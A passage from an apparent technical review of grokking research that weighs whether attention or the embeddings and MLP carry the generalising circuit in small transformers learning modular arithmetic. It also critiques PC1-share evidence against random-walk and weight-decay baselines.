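*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) provides better evidence that attention can be the slowest part of a transformer to learn. A one-layer transformer was trained to take 16 numbers and output the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The loss hardly improved at first, then dropped suddenly. Between steps 50 and 150, while the loss was still almost flat, the proportion of attention on the right tokens was rising.

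Gopalani and Hu then took parts of a trained network, held them fixed and retrained everything else from random weights. The plateau disappeared when they fixed the embeddings together with W_Q and W_K, but remained when they fixed the MLP, or the embeddings without the attention weights. Hidajat and colleagues did not directly compare attention and the MLP in this way.

However, this is not grokking. The network saw new examples at every step and had no weight decay, so attention was slow to learn for some reason other than a memorised solution. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a similar result for tasks in which each output depends on a few of the inputs. The loss fell in sudden steps as the network found the inputs for one output after another, and an intervention on attention removed the delay. In both studies the network had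 to pick a few tokens out of many, which is much harder than the search in modular addition.

### Layer normalisation

Singh and colleagues changed the inputs to attention and the MLP by adding layer normalisation at different points in a one-layer transformer with four heads. Layer normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size, so its length no longer carries information. They trained each version on addition modulo 113, using the three-token input and five seeds.

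| Inputs normalised | Result |
|---|---|
| MLP | fastest generalisation |
| MLP and all of attention | slower than MLP alone |
| All of attention | slightly faster than no normalisation |
| Values only | much faster than no normalisation, but slower than MLP alone |
| Queries and keys only | no generalisation within 10,000 steps |

Normalising the inputs to queries and keys also lowered the entropy of attention, a measure of how widely attention is spread. Over three tokens, entropy ranges from 0, when one token gets all the attention, to ln 3, or about 1.1, when the shares are equal. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention became too concentrated to bring in both numbers. This fits the condition that every informative token needs a share. However, Hidajat and colleagues found that encouraging concentration helped. The five-token input has more to ignore, which may explain the difference.

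Low entropy probably isn't the whole explanation. With four heads, one could attend to a and another to b, so the model could attend to both numbers even if each head's attention is concentrated. The version with all of attention's inputs normalised, including those to the queries and keys, still generalised.

The largest gain came from normalising the MLP's input. Singh and colleagues found that a memorising network without normalisation depended heavily on the length of the vectors entering its MLP. Removing that information greatly increased the training loss. This dependence weakened as the network grokked. In this benchmark, the way the MLP memorises seems to affect the delay more than the attention pattern does. That is compatible with Hidajat and colleagues' condition on the MLP, but it weakens the case that attention is the main cause of the delay.

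### Clustering heads

Attention has a larger role in sparse modular addition. In the version Odonnat and colleagues studied, the input has 12 tokens, and the answer is the sum of the first five modulo 2 or 3. The other seven vary but don't affect the answer. Most of the experiments used two-dimensional vectors so that the researchers could plot every step of the computation.

The network often learned what Odonnat and colleagues call a clustering head. In its ideal form, it attends only to the first five tokens and treats them alike. When the tokens are zeros and ones, the pooled vector depends only on the number of ones, so there are six clusters, one for each count from zero to five. The MLP only has to label each cluster as even or odd.

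Training usually had two stages. In one run, the pooled vectors had no clear structure at epoch 244 and formed clusters by epoch 260. The MLP learned to label all the clusters between epochs 340 and 365. *A Mechanistic Study of Transformers Training Dynamics*, the ICML 2026 version of this work, also reports two-stage learning. This order supports the idea that the MLP needs suitable inputs before it can learn, but the embeddings and W_V help form the clusters as well as the attention pattern. The study is about loss plateaus rather than grokking.

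In many runs, attention never concentrated entirely on the first five tokens. W_V mapped the irrelevant tokens that still received attention to nearly the same point, so they no longer affected the answer. Odonnat and colleagues also show a case in which the final attention pattern strongly resembled the one before training. A network can evidently learn to ignore irrelevant tokens without completely reorganising its attention pattern.

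### What this view predicts about the weights

If a network can't generalise until its attention pattern is in place, W_Q and W_K have to reach a suitable state first, even if W_V, W_O and the MLP do all the arithmetic. The change in W_Q and W_K could be small. In a one-layer network, the query at "=" is the same for every input, so the pattern there depends only on the keys' dot products with a single vector.

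A change in the attention pattern need not produce a high PC1 share. During the plateau that Hidajat and colleagues describe, weight decay alone could produce a high share while attention learns nothing. When attention later shifted to the informative tokens, the weights would probably move in a new direction, and the share could fall. Xu's finding that W_Q and W_K have lower shares than W_V therefore doesn't count against the view that generalisation waits for the attention pattern.

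## The case that the generalising circuit forms in the embeddings and the MLP

The view that a grokked transformer computes mostly in its embeddings and MLP dates from 2023, when Nanda and colleagues worked out how one adds numbers. They studied what the finished weights compute, whereas Xu's later preprints mostly study how the weights change during training. In the circuit they found, the embeddings represent numbers as points on circles, and the rest of the network adds the numbers by rotation. The MLP does much of the trigonometry this requires. Attention does some of it too, but later work on networks with other designs suggests that attention isn't needed for it.

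### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues' network has the same design as Mehendale and Chopra's but does addition modulo 113. At frequency k, the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around a circle k times, so the number a is at the angle wa, where w = k × 360°/113. The embedding matrix W_E encodes the cosine and sine of each number's angle at a handful of frequencies. In the network they analysed most closely, six frequencies were prominent in W_E, and the later layers used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

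For example, 60 + 70 is 130, which is 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, each increase of 1 is a turn of about 44.6°. Leaving out full turns, 60 is at 156.1° and 70 is at 242.1°. These angles add up to 398.2°, which is the same direction as 38.2°, the angle for 17. The wrap-around after 112 needs no special treatment because angles on a circle also wrap around.

The network has coordinates rather than angles, so it needs the addition formulas:

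cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The cosine and sine are −0.914 and 0.405 for 60, and −0.468 and −0.884 for 70. The first formula gives 0.428 + 0.358 = 0.786 and the second gives −0.189 + 0.808 = 0.619, which are the cosine and sine for 17.

The last step is to score every possible answer c by how close its angle is to that of the sum:

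cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For a fixed c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this step is a weighted sum of the two computed values. W_out and W_U can compute it without another nonlinearity.

One frequency isn't enough, because several answers lie at almost the same angle. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998 and the right one scores 1. The other frequencies separate them:

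| Frequency | Score of 17 (correct) | Score of 25 | Score of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

The trained network weights the frequencies somewhat unequally, but the principle is the same.

### Where the products come from

The embeddings supply cos(wa) and cos(wb) separately, but the addition formulas contain products such as cos(wa) cos(wb). Only attention, which can mix tokens in proportions that vary with the input, or the MLP's nonlinear function can produce these products.

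Nanda and colleagues found that attention does part of the multiplication. The "=" position gives almost no attention to itself, so the shares on a and b add up to nearly one. Write x for cos(wa) and y for cos(wb). In simplified form, a head's share on a is 0.5 + γ(x − y), where γ is a constant, and its share on b is the rest. If the values that the head moves are also x and y, its output is

(0.5 + γ(x − y)) x + (0.5 − γ(x − y)) y = 0.5(x + y) + γ(x − y)²

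The squared difference contains the term −2γxy, which provides the product used in the formula. Two of the four heads work roughly like this, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The attention patterns of the other two heads vary in opposite directions, so their variations cancel. Together these two heads pass on all five frequencies and in effect make the embeddings larger. Nanda and colleagues suspect that this compensates for weight decay, which keeps W_E small.

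The products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 therefore presumably come from the MLP. A hidden unit that squared its input would turn x + y into x² + y² + 2xy, which again contains the product. ReLU equals half its input plus half the absolute value of its input, and the absolute value rises on both sides of zero, much as a square does. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

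By the end of the MLP, the addition formulas are complete. Nanda and colleagues combined W_out and W_U into one matrix and found that it responds to only ten directions in the hidden units, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along the cosine direction for frequency 14, the hidden units' activity was mainly 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb). The two coefficients are nearly equal in size, as the formula requires. Across all ten directions, the single term that the theory predicts explained 93–98% of the variation.

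### Removing parts of the circuit

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing or replacing parts of the trained network and measuring the loss. Random guessing among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Remove the output of all attention heads | 24.3 |
| Let only the MLP's result reach W_U | 0.00000091 |
| Replace the 433 hidden units with their quadratic formulas | 0.00000025 |
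| Keep only the ten directions of the hidden units | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

The third row is the best evidence for the MLP. Attention's output normally reaches W_U both through the MLP and directly through the residual stream. Blocking the direct route left accuracy unchanged, so attention's output must pass through the MLP to be useful. The last two rows show that the ten directions are the only part of the hidden units that the answer depends on. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, probably by removing leftovers of memorisation.

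Removing attention causes a large loss, but this result is much less informative than it seems. Only attention can bring a and b to the "=" position, so removing it must destroy the answer whether or not attention does any of the arithmetic.

For the embeddings, Nanda and colleagues rely mainly on the regular pattern in W_E. Mehendale and Chopra test the embeddings more directly. In their grokked transformers, reducing W_E to roughly the 8 strongest of its 97 singular directions preserved 99.7% of test accuracy. Random subspaces of the same size preserved about 1%, which is chance.

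Nanda and colleagues found versions of the circuit with four other random seeds, with two layers, with moduli 53 and 109, and with different amounts of training data. The number of frequencies varied, typically between three and five. However, the embeddings' concentration on a few frequencies depended on weight decay. Networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training, also grokked, but neither their embeddings nor their unembeddings were concentrated in this way.

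### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Once they knew the final frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could look for them earlier in training. They defined two measures, both computed from the network's scores:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the components of the scores at the key frequencies remain. It is low once the generalising circuit works well on its own.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those components are missing. It is low while memorised answers are enough to fit the training data.

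In the main run, the two measures divided training into three phases.

| Phase | Steps | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network gradually shifts from recalling memorised answers for the training pairs to computing them. The ordinary loss curves barely show this shift. Training loss hardly changes, and test loss stays high until cleanup because the remaining memorised answers still interfere on unseen pairs. All five seeds had finished memorising by about step 1,400, but they reached the later phases at different times.

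These measures are good evidence that the circuit forms before test accuracy jumps, but they are little help in locating it, because they depend only on the scores, which every matrix affects. Nanda and colleagues also examined the weights directly, measuring how concentrated W_E and the combined W_out and W_U were on a few frequencies. Both became more concentrated slowly at first and then sharply during cleanup. The team did not track the attention projections in the same way, so attention could have changed just as much, or earlier.

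### The clock and the pizza

Attention's share of the arithmetic varies between networks. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Zhong, Liu and colleagues, calls the method of adding angles the Clock and describes a second method, the Pizza. According to the summary in *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), the numbers form circles in the embeddings in both methods, but the later steps differ.

In the Pizza algorithm, attention only has to average the two embeddings. At frequency 14, the points for 60 and 70 are (−0.914, 0.405) and (−0.468, −0.884). Their midpoint is (−0.691, −0.240), which lies at 199.1°, halfway between the angles of the two numbers. Doubling that angle gives 398.2°, which is equivalent to 38.2°, again the angle of 17. The MLP does the doubling because it is a nonlinear operation.

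The method works poorly when two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to use. Different pairs are opposite at different frequencies, so a network can make up for this by combining several circles. That fits the finding in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel.

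Zhong and colleagues found sharp transitions between the Clock and Pizza methods as they varied the network's width and the strength of attention. Attention can do some of the multiplication, as in Nanda and colleagues' network, or it can only average, which leaves the MLP to supply all the nonlinearity. This counts against any general claim that the generalising computation forms in attention. But a Pizza network still depends on W_V and W_O to carry the circular embeddings to the "=" position without distorting them.

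The two methods may also be more similar than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) compared the hidden units of a Pizza transformer and a Clock transformer. Each unit responded to numbers at roughly regular intervals. In the Pizza network, which worked modulo 59, a unit with frequency 15 responded strongly to numbers about four apart, since 59/15 is about 3.9. A group of such units narrows the answer down to a set of regularly spaced candidates, and several groups with different spacings single out one. The paper likens this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. At this level of description, the MLPs of the two networks do the same thing, and the networks differ mainly in how much of the multiplication attention has already done.

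### Grokking without attention

Networks without attention can also grok. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, trained a network with two layers of weights to add modulo 97. Its input has 194 entries, all zero except for a 1 marking the first number and another marking the second. The hidden units square their inputs. Trained on 49% of the addition table, the network first fitted the training data and generalised much later, even though Gromov used plain gradient descent without weight decay or any other regularisation.

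Gromov also wrote down weights that solve the task. Each hidden unit has a frequency and adds cos A and cos B, where A = wa + φ₁ and B = wb + φ₂, and φ₁ and φ₂ are random shifts. Squaring the sum gives

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

Only the cos(A + B) term is useful. The second layer multiplies each hidden unit by cos(wc + φ₃) to get its contribution to the score of answer c. If φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, the shifts cancel in one term of the result, which leaves ½ cos(w(a + b − c)), the same function that scores answers in the transformer. The other terms keep random shifts, so they largely cancel out when the network sums many hidden units.

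Training produced nearly the same solution. The weights became periodic, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero. While the network was only memorising, its weights and activations had no periodic structure. The solution also works with ReLU, although it needs more hidden units to be fully accurate. Gromov notes that both transformers and MLPs failed to generalise on some rules, such as a³ + ab² + b, even when trained on more than 90% of the table.

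In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (May 2026), Verma extended the comparison to three deeper networks without attention, also on addition modulo 97. These were a four-layer MLP; an LSTM, which reads the input one token at a time and keeps a running memory; and Mamba, a newer design that also carries a running state from token to token. Verma trained each kind 70 times, using ten seeds at each of seven weight decay strengths.

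The MLP grokked in 13 of its 70 runs. All ten seeds succeeded at a weight decay of 0.07, three at 0.05 and none below that. Verma puts the threshold for grokking at about 0.051 for the MLP, 0.037 for the LSTM and 0.014 for Mamba, compared with 0.016 for a standard transformer. The MLP needed about three times as much decay as the transformer, but Mamba, which has no attention, needed no more than the transformer. Attention is therefore not the only thing that can make grokking easier than it is in the MLP. Weaker decay usually means a longer delay before grokking, so the thresholds depend on how long training lasts (10,000 passes through the data for the MLP), and longer runs might bring them closer together.

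These results show that grokking doesn't require attention, but not that attention stays unchanged when a transformer groks. Gromov's network receives both numbers in its first layer, whereas a transformer has to learn to bring them together. Fixing a transformer's attention to be uniform is a better test of whether its attention pattern has to change.

### Counting the directions that the outputs need

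Mehendale and Chopra's October 2026 preprint follows individual matrices through the transition. They trained their one-layer transformer with 30 random seeds at the normal weight decay. They developed their measures on the first 15 runs, 14 of which grokked, and kept the other 15, all of which grokked, as a check. They then repeated the runs, saving the weights every 250 steps, and aligned the 29 grokked runs by onset, the point where each reached 95% test accuracy, because averaging at a fixed step would mix networks that had grokked with networks that hadn't.

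Their main measure is the output count, d_out. To compute it for one matrix, they keep its k strongest singular directions, set the other singular values to zero, and leave the rest of the network alone. They then compare the network's scores on the test inputs before and after this change. The output count is the smallest k for which

‖f_k − f‖ ≤ 0.1 × ‖f‖

where f lists all the original scores and f_k all the new ones. For networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing among answers, they first subtract each input's average score, because it doesn't affect the probabilities.

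Counting how many directions the network needs to keep its test accuracy would be simpler, but it can mislead because accuracy depends only on which score is highest. Suppose that removing some weak directions lowers the correct answer's lead by 0.2. If the lead was 0.1, the prediction changes, and the directions seem necessary. If the lead later grows to 0.5, removing them no longer changes the prediction, so they seem useless, although they contribute exactly as much as before.

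This happened in a network that Mehendale and Chopra trained for comparison, a plain MLP with 128 squaring hidden units, much like Gromov's. Between steps 12,500 and 20,000, just after it grokked, the number of directions it needed for 99% of its accuracy fell from about 110 to 65, while the median lead of the correct answer rose from 0.11 to 0.47. The number of directions its outputs depended on was 122 of 128 both before the onset and at step 20,000.

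### How the count falls as the transformer groks

In the transformer, the output count itself fell. Mehendale and Chopra call this "subspace crystallization".

| Steps from onset | Test accuracy | Output count of W_E, W_in, W_out and W_U |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 before | 16% | 27–53 |
| 500 before | 82% | 17–24 |
| At onset | 97% | 11–17 |
| 3,000 after | 100% | 9–14 |

The counts for W_in, W_out and W_U had completed half their fall 740–960 steps before the onset, when test accuracy was about 60%. The count for W_E reached its halfway point at about the onset and kept falling afterwards. In the seven memorising runs, the counts fell slowly and ended two to nine times as high as in the grokked networks. The memorising run with the normal weight decay had final counts ranging from 23 for W_E to 55 for W_U.

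Mehendale and Chopra also tracked restricted and excluded loss. Restricted loss had completed half of its fall about 2,000 steps before the onset, so the generalising circuit was already working fairly well by then. Excluded loss had completed half of its rise about 1,000 steps before the onset, at nearly the same time as the counts for the MLP matrices and W_U were halfway down. The narrowing therefore coincides with the removal of memorised answers and comes about 1,000 steps after the main improvement in the circuit. This makes it better evidence of where the network discards its memorised solution than of where it builds the new one.

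The time course covers W_E, W_in, W_out and W_U. Mehendale and Chopra report no output count for the four attention projections, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, at any point in training, so their data don't show whether attention narrowed earlier, later or not at all. Their results establish that the embeddings and the MLP change a great deal during grokking, but not that they change more than attention.

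A fall in a matrix's count also doesn't prove that the change began in that matrix. The count for W_in depends on the vectors it receives as well as on its own weights. If attention started to deliver information along fewer directions, the directions of W_in that handled the rest would no longer affect the output, and the count would fall even if W_in hadn't changed.

### Why plain MLPs don't narrow in the same way

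None of the plain MLPs narrowed while grokking, however, so a network can evidently grok without reducing the number of directions its outputs depend on. The MLP described above, trained with mean-squared error, finished with an output count of 127 out of 128, higher than the 116 of an untrained network. MLPs trained with cross-entropy, as the transformer was, had counts of about 120 both just before and just after the onset, and these fell to between 70 and 81 only much later in training.

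Mehendale and Chopra attribute the difference to the architecture. In the transformer, both numbers go through the same embedding matrix, and about four frequencies account for 90% of its structure. Each frequency needs a cosine and a sine, which makes about eight directions, close to the final counts for W_E, W_out and W_U. Attention writes to almost the same directions that W_in reads from, so the transformer's MLP receives input already confined to a small space. A plain MLP has separate inputs for the two numbers and needs four directions per frequency. It also spreads its weights over most of the 48 available frequencies.

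The loss function and the rate of weight shrinkage are two other possible explanations for why the MLPs didn't narrow to fewer frequencies during the transition. Mean-squared error does force a network to use many frequencies, because its target is exactly 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all the others. Leaving out a single frequency changes such an output by √(2/97), or about 14%, which is more than the 10% that the output count allows. But the loss function can't be the whole explanation, since the MLPs trained with cross-entropy didn't narrow either. Raising the weight decay of a cross-entropy MLP to match the transformer's shrinkage per step moved its onset from step 10,100 to step 2,300, but its count was still 118 at the end.

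The architectural explanation is plausible but untested. The close match between attention's output and the MLP's input was just as strong in the memorising runs, so it can't produce the narrowing by itself. Gromov mentions earlier networks that grokked with a trainable embedding followed by an MLP and no attention. Measuring the output count in one of those networks would show whether a shared embedding is enough to make the MLP narrow or whether attention is also needed.

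## Does movement along one direction show structural change?

The PC1 share depends only on the shape of a matrix's path through training, whereas Mehendale and Chopra's output count depends on what the network computes. A high share shows that grokking happens in the attention weights only if narrow paths are unusual and come from learning rather than from weight decay, and both assumptions are doubtful.

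### Narrow movement can be small or have no effect

The PC1 share is a ratio, so the length of the path cancels out. If one matrix moves a hundred times as far as another along a path of the same shape, both have the same PC1 share. The shares alone therefore can't show which matrix changed more, and Xu's comparison of attention with the MLP doesn't report distances.

Weights can move a long way without changing the network's behaviour. Suppose W_Q gradually doubles in size during training while W_K shrinks by the same factor. Ignoring bias terms, every query-key dot product stays the same, and so does the attention pattern. Yet both matrices move in straight lines and have PC1 shares of 100%.

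A high PC1 share doesn't guarantee a straight path either. If a matrix moves steadily in one direction for the first half of training, then turns 90 degrees and continues at the same speed, its PC1 share is 80%. Xu calls paths above 70% "effectively rank-1", so this one would qualify.

### The PC1 share of a random walk

Paths made of purely random steps also have high PC1 shares. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out how high. If a walk has many steps and far more dimensions than steps, the share of its k-th principal direction is

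share of direction k = 6 / (π²k²)

The first direction therefore accounts for about 61% of the variance, the second for 15% and the third for 7%.

A random walk in a space of thousands of dimensions has most of its spread along the direction that separates early points from late ones. Each random step is almost at right angles to all the earlier steps, so it hardly ever undoes them. The squared distance between two points therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps between them, which leaves early points far from late ones. *the purposeful drunkard*, a LessWrong post about how easily people overinterpret such patterns, treats the random walk as the null hypothesis for ordered data.

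Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's formula closely matched a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. It also held when the steps were larger in some directions than in others. Momentum, which makes each update partly repeat the previous ones, has no effect over a long enough walk. Xu's matrices have at least 16,384 weights, and a typical path has between 30 and about 100 saved copies, so the formula should apply. The exact share for a walk with equal steps is 61% at both 30 and 101 copies.

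The 68–83% that Xu found in modular arithmetic is still above this baseline, but by much less than the phrase "effectively one-dimensional" would suggest. Two of Xu's other results look less remarkable beside a random walk:

- Without centring, a random walk has a share of 8/π², or 81%. The networks that grokked in Xu's uncentred study of several tasks at once had only 49–77%, so their paths were less concentrated than a random walk's.
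- In the attention-only networks, Xu needed three or four directions to capture 90% of the variance. A random walk with equal steps needs six, and one whose steps shrink exponentially needs only four. Xu used plain stochastic gradient descent, whose steps shrink as the gradient does. A largely random path could therefore look almost as narrow.

Real training does have some consistent direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein examined ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million weights. The variances along its principal directions resembled those of a random walk, except that the first was much larger. They compare this to a random walk with drift, which adds steady movement in one direction to the random steps. A first direction with well over 61% of the variance is good evidence of drift, but it doesn't show what causes the drift.

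### The MLP figures don't fit the baseline

The random-walk result also shows a problem in Xu's comparison. The share for every weight matrix in the deepest layer supposedly exceeded that of Xu's random walks by more than three standard deviations, but the MLP shares are only 40–60%, and a random walk with equal steps has a share of 61%.

Xu's random walks copy the real step lengths, so the baseline needn't be exactly 61%. If the steps shrink exponentially over a small part of the run, the baseline rises to about 69%, which makes the discrepancy larger. The baseline can also fall to about 50% if a walk has one large step at the very beginning, another at the very end and almost no movement in between. For an MLP matrix at 40% to exceed its baseline, the step lengths would have to be even more uneven than that. Xu does not report the baseline percentages, so readers can't check whether they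 were.

Three standard deviations may also be a very small difference. For a 128 × 128 matrix with 101 saved copies, the shares of different random walks with equal steps have a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so a matrix could pass Xu's test with a share of 62%.

Alternatively, the figures may describe different matrices. The same preprint reports shares of 70–90% "across weight matrices" for the runs that grokked, using the deepest layer as an example. If those matrices include the MLP's, the lower MLP figures must come mainly from other layers, and attention had little or no advantage in the deepest one. If they don't, the comparison with random walks may cover only the attention projections. It is unclear from Xu's description which reading is right.

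### How weight decay produces a straight path

Weight decay is an obvious source of drift. Xu trained the modular arithmetic and Dyck-1 networks with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.0, so decay multiplies their weights by 0.999 at each step. If a matrix receives no other updates, then after t steps

W_t − W_0 = −(1 − 0.999^t) × W_0

Every difference from the initial matrix W_0 is a multiple of W_0, so the path is a straight line and the PC1 share is 100%, even though the matrix has learned nothing.

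Learning can lower the PC1 share. As an illustration rather than a published finding, suppose that a matrix decays in this way for 20,000 steps, and that a learned component at right angles to W_0 and half as large appears suddenly at step 2,900 and then stays constant. With a copy saved every 200 steps, including the starting matrix, the PC1 share is about 88%, which is lower than for the matrix that only decayed.

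The result depends on the size of the learned component, but not in a way that would help to detect it:

| Size of learned component, relative to W_0 | PC1 share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 1 | 93% |
| 2 | 98% |

A high share could mean that either decay or a single learned change dominates the path. A matrix that learned in several directions at different times would usually have a lower share than any in the table.

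Weight decay makes random movement less concentrated along one direction, because it gradually erases old steps. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analysed random walks with a constant pull towards zero, which is how weight decay acts. At a strength of 0.001 per step, such a walk wanders at a nearly constant distance from zero after roughly 500 steps. Over 20,000 steps, the first direction accounts for only about 10% of the variance, provided the walk doesn't start with large weights that then decay.

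The gap between attention and the MLP could therefore arise without any difference in what the two learn. If the decay of the starting weights accounts for about 80% of the variance in an attention matrix but only 50% in an MLP matrix, and random movement accounts for the rest, their PC1 shares would be slightly above 80% and 50%, close to the values Xu reports. Larger starting weights or less noisy gradients in attention would be enough to produce this difference.

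### How far Adam limits this explanation

A path of pure decay is less likely than this calculation suggests, because AdamW rescales gradients so that even tiny ones can produce updates of about 0.001 per weight. In Xu's Dyck-1 network, the starting singular values imply a typical weight of about 0.06 in W_Q. Weight decay shrinks a weight of that size by only 0.00006 per step, so a small but consistent gradient would easily outweigh it.

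Gradient noise alone could obscure the straight path that weight decay produces. If each update moved every weight by about 0.001 in a random direction, the noise would contribute around five times as much variance as the decay over 20,000 steps, so the share of variance along one direction would be low. Decay can dominate only where gradient updates are much smaller than this or largely cancel out.

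AdamW stops rescaling gradients when they become extremely small, because it adds a constant, ε, to the running average of each gradient's size before dividing by the sum. Mehendale and Chopra found that this happened late in the training of their plain MLPs, when the running average was below ε for 87–100% of the weights and AdamW behaved like ordinary gradient descent with momentum. It is unknown whether Xu's transformers reached that point.

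The most direct evidence comes from Xu's *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, which found that the gradient supplied most of the movement along the leading direction before grokking, and weight decay supplied most of it at grokking. Weight decay is therefore a plausible cause of the narrow path around and after the transition, but probably not of the whole path. Xu computed these directions from five successive weight changes, so they may differ from the PC1 direction of the full run.

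In Xu's much slower setting for addition, the PC1 shares were lower but still well above the random-walk baseline. This doesn't rule out decay as the cause, because the slow and fast settings allow almost the same total decay. Decay shrank the weights by only 0.000005 of their size at each step in the slow setting, but the network took almost 200 times as many steps to grok. By then, decay alone would have reduced the starting weights to 5.8% of their original size, compared with 5.5% in the fast setting.

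A simple test could separate the two explanations. For each saved copy, one could remove the part of the difference that points along W_0, then recalculate the PC1 share and report how much movement remains. If substantial movement remained and attention still had a narrower path than the MLP, the simplest form of the decay explanation would fail. Xu's published analyses don't include this calculation.

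### Memorising runs as controls

Most of Xu's controls are runs without weight decay. They don't help separate learning from decay, because removing weight decay usually prevents grokking within the training budget and also removes the straight path towards zero. So both explanations predict a lower share in these runs.

The better control is a run with the same weight decay that never generalises. In Xu's modular arithmetic experiments, the networks trained on a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab failed to grok even with a decay of 1.0. Their PC1 shares seem to have been high too, since the abstract gives a range of 68–83% for all 36 conditions, including these two operations and the runs without decay. Xu also reports that the first direction dominated for every operation and that every operation exceeded the random-walk baseline by more than five standard deviations.

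The evidence is incomplete, however. The preprint's main text gives 68–83% as the range for the runs that grokked, and Xu lists no separate percentages for the two failed operations. The failed runs may also have trained for longer, since Xu stopped training soon after a network grokked but let the others continue for up to 200,000 steps. But if the abstract is correct, a high share in the attention weights doesn't distinguish networks that generalise from networks that don't.

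The results for memorising runs vary widely between studies:

| Task | Weight decay | PC1 share of memorising runs |
|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic, operations that can grok | none | "moderately high" |
| a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab | 1.0 | 68–83%, if the abstract is correct |
| Three arithmetic tasks at once | none | 70–80%, without centring |
| Dyck-1 and SCAN | none | 15–30% |

The low shares on Dyck-1 and SCAN don't match the earlier finding for modular arithmetic, although Xu says they do. The figure of 15–30% is itself surprising because it is far below the 61% for a random walk, even though these runs have no weight decay to pull the weights back. Xu doesn't explain the low values. The loss may have kept returning the weights to the same region, or the step lengths may have been very uneven.

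The controls for modular arithmetic weren't entirely free of grokking either. Of the 12 runs without weight decay on the four operations that can grok, Xu mentions one that generalised late, at step 41,700.

Xu also says the gap between attention and MLP weights is consistent with an "attention-dominated pattern" in modular arithmetic, but the modular arithmetic study had no MLP weights to compare. The documentation for SCAN is unclear too, so Dyck-1 is the only task with a clearly documented comparison.

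Mehendale and Chopra's one memorising run at the normal weight decay would be another suitable control. They also trained plain MLPs on randomly shuffled answers, where there is no rule to learn. Training transformers on shuffled answers, with the usual weight decay and the same number of steps as the networks that grok, would give more controls. If these transformers' attention weights also had higher PC1 shares than their MLP weights, the gap would not depend on generalisation.

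### The share depends on when measurement stops

The PC1 share changes as training continues. In Xu's Dyck-1 run, it fell by 35 percentage points to about 52%, which is within the MLP range and below the 61% for a random walk. This fall was larger than the gap of about 28 points between the midpoints of the attention and MLP ranges. Comparisons between matrices therefore have to use the same period of training, and preferably several periods.

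The transition may also have little influence on the result. On Dyck-1, only about 12 of the 101 saved copies come from the transition, between steps 600 and 2,900. A share calculated over the whole run mostly reflects where the weights were before and after the transition, including the long period in which weight decay compressed a network that already generalised. Recalculating the share for a window around the transition would be more informative. The random-walk baseline would still be about 61%, because it hardly depends on the length of the walk.

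Weight decay may help to explain why the share kept rising on SCAN. Xu used a learning rate of 0.0001 for SCAN, so decay shrank the weights at one-tenth of the Dyck-1 rate. Decay alone would have left about half of each starting weight when the SCAN networks reached a stable 98%, between steps 6,500 and 7,200. It would have left only 5.5% when the Dyck-1 run reached a stable 98%. By that stage, the straight movement towards zero was nearly over on Dyck-1 but still under way on SCAN.

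This can't be the full explanation, because the share on Dyck-1 started to fall at step 600, when decay alone would still have left 55% of the starting weights. Xu suggests that the SCAN encoder settles before the decoder, which is also possible. Xu trained other SCAN networks at the Dyck-1 learning rate of 0.001, and two of them grokked at steps 1,700 and 2,500, but the published PC1 results cover only the lower rate. If the share also fell in the runs at 0.001, the difference between the tasks would probably come from the learning rate rather than the encoder.

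Xu's interpretation of the fall on Dyck-1 is another problem for the case for attention. According to Xu, the path narrows while the network memorises, then spreads out as it moves to the general solution. In modular arithmetic, Xu also found that successive updates to the attention weights before grokking were spread over more directions than in the runs without weight decay, and attributes this to the formation of the generalising circuit. If forming that circuit spreads out the movement, the lower PC1 share of the MLP weights could be a sign that more of the circuit forms there.

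## Is low rank in attention a result of grokking?

Neither the rank of the matrices nor their paths is evidence that attention has a special role in grokking. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, W_Q and W_K end up with very low rank whether or not the network generalises. The MLP matrices, W_in and W_out, differ most between grokked and memorising runs.

### Grokked and memorising runs compared

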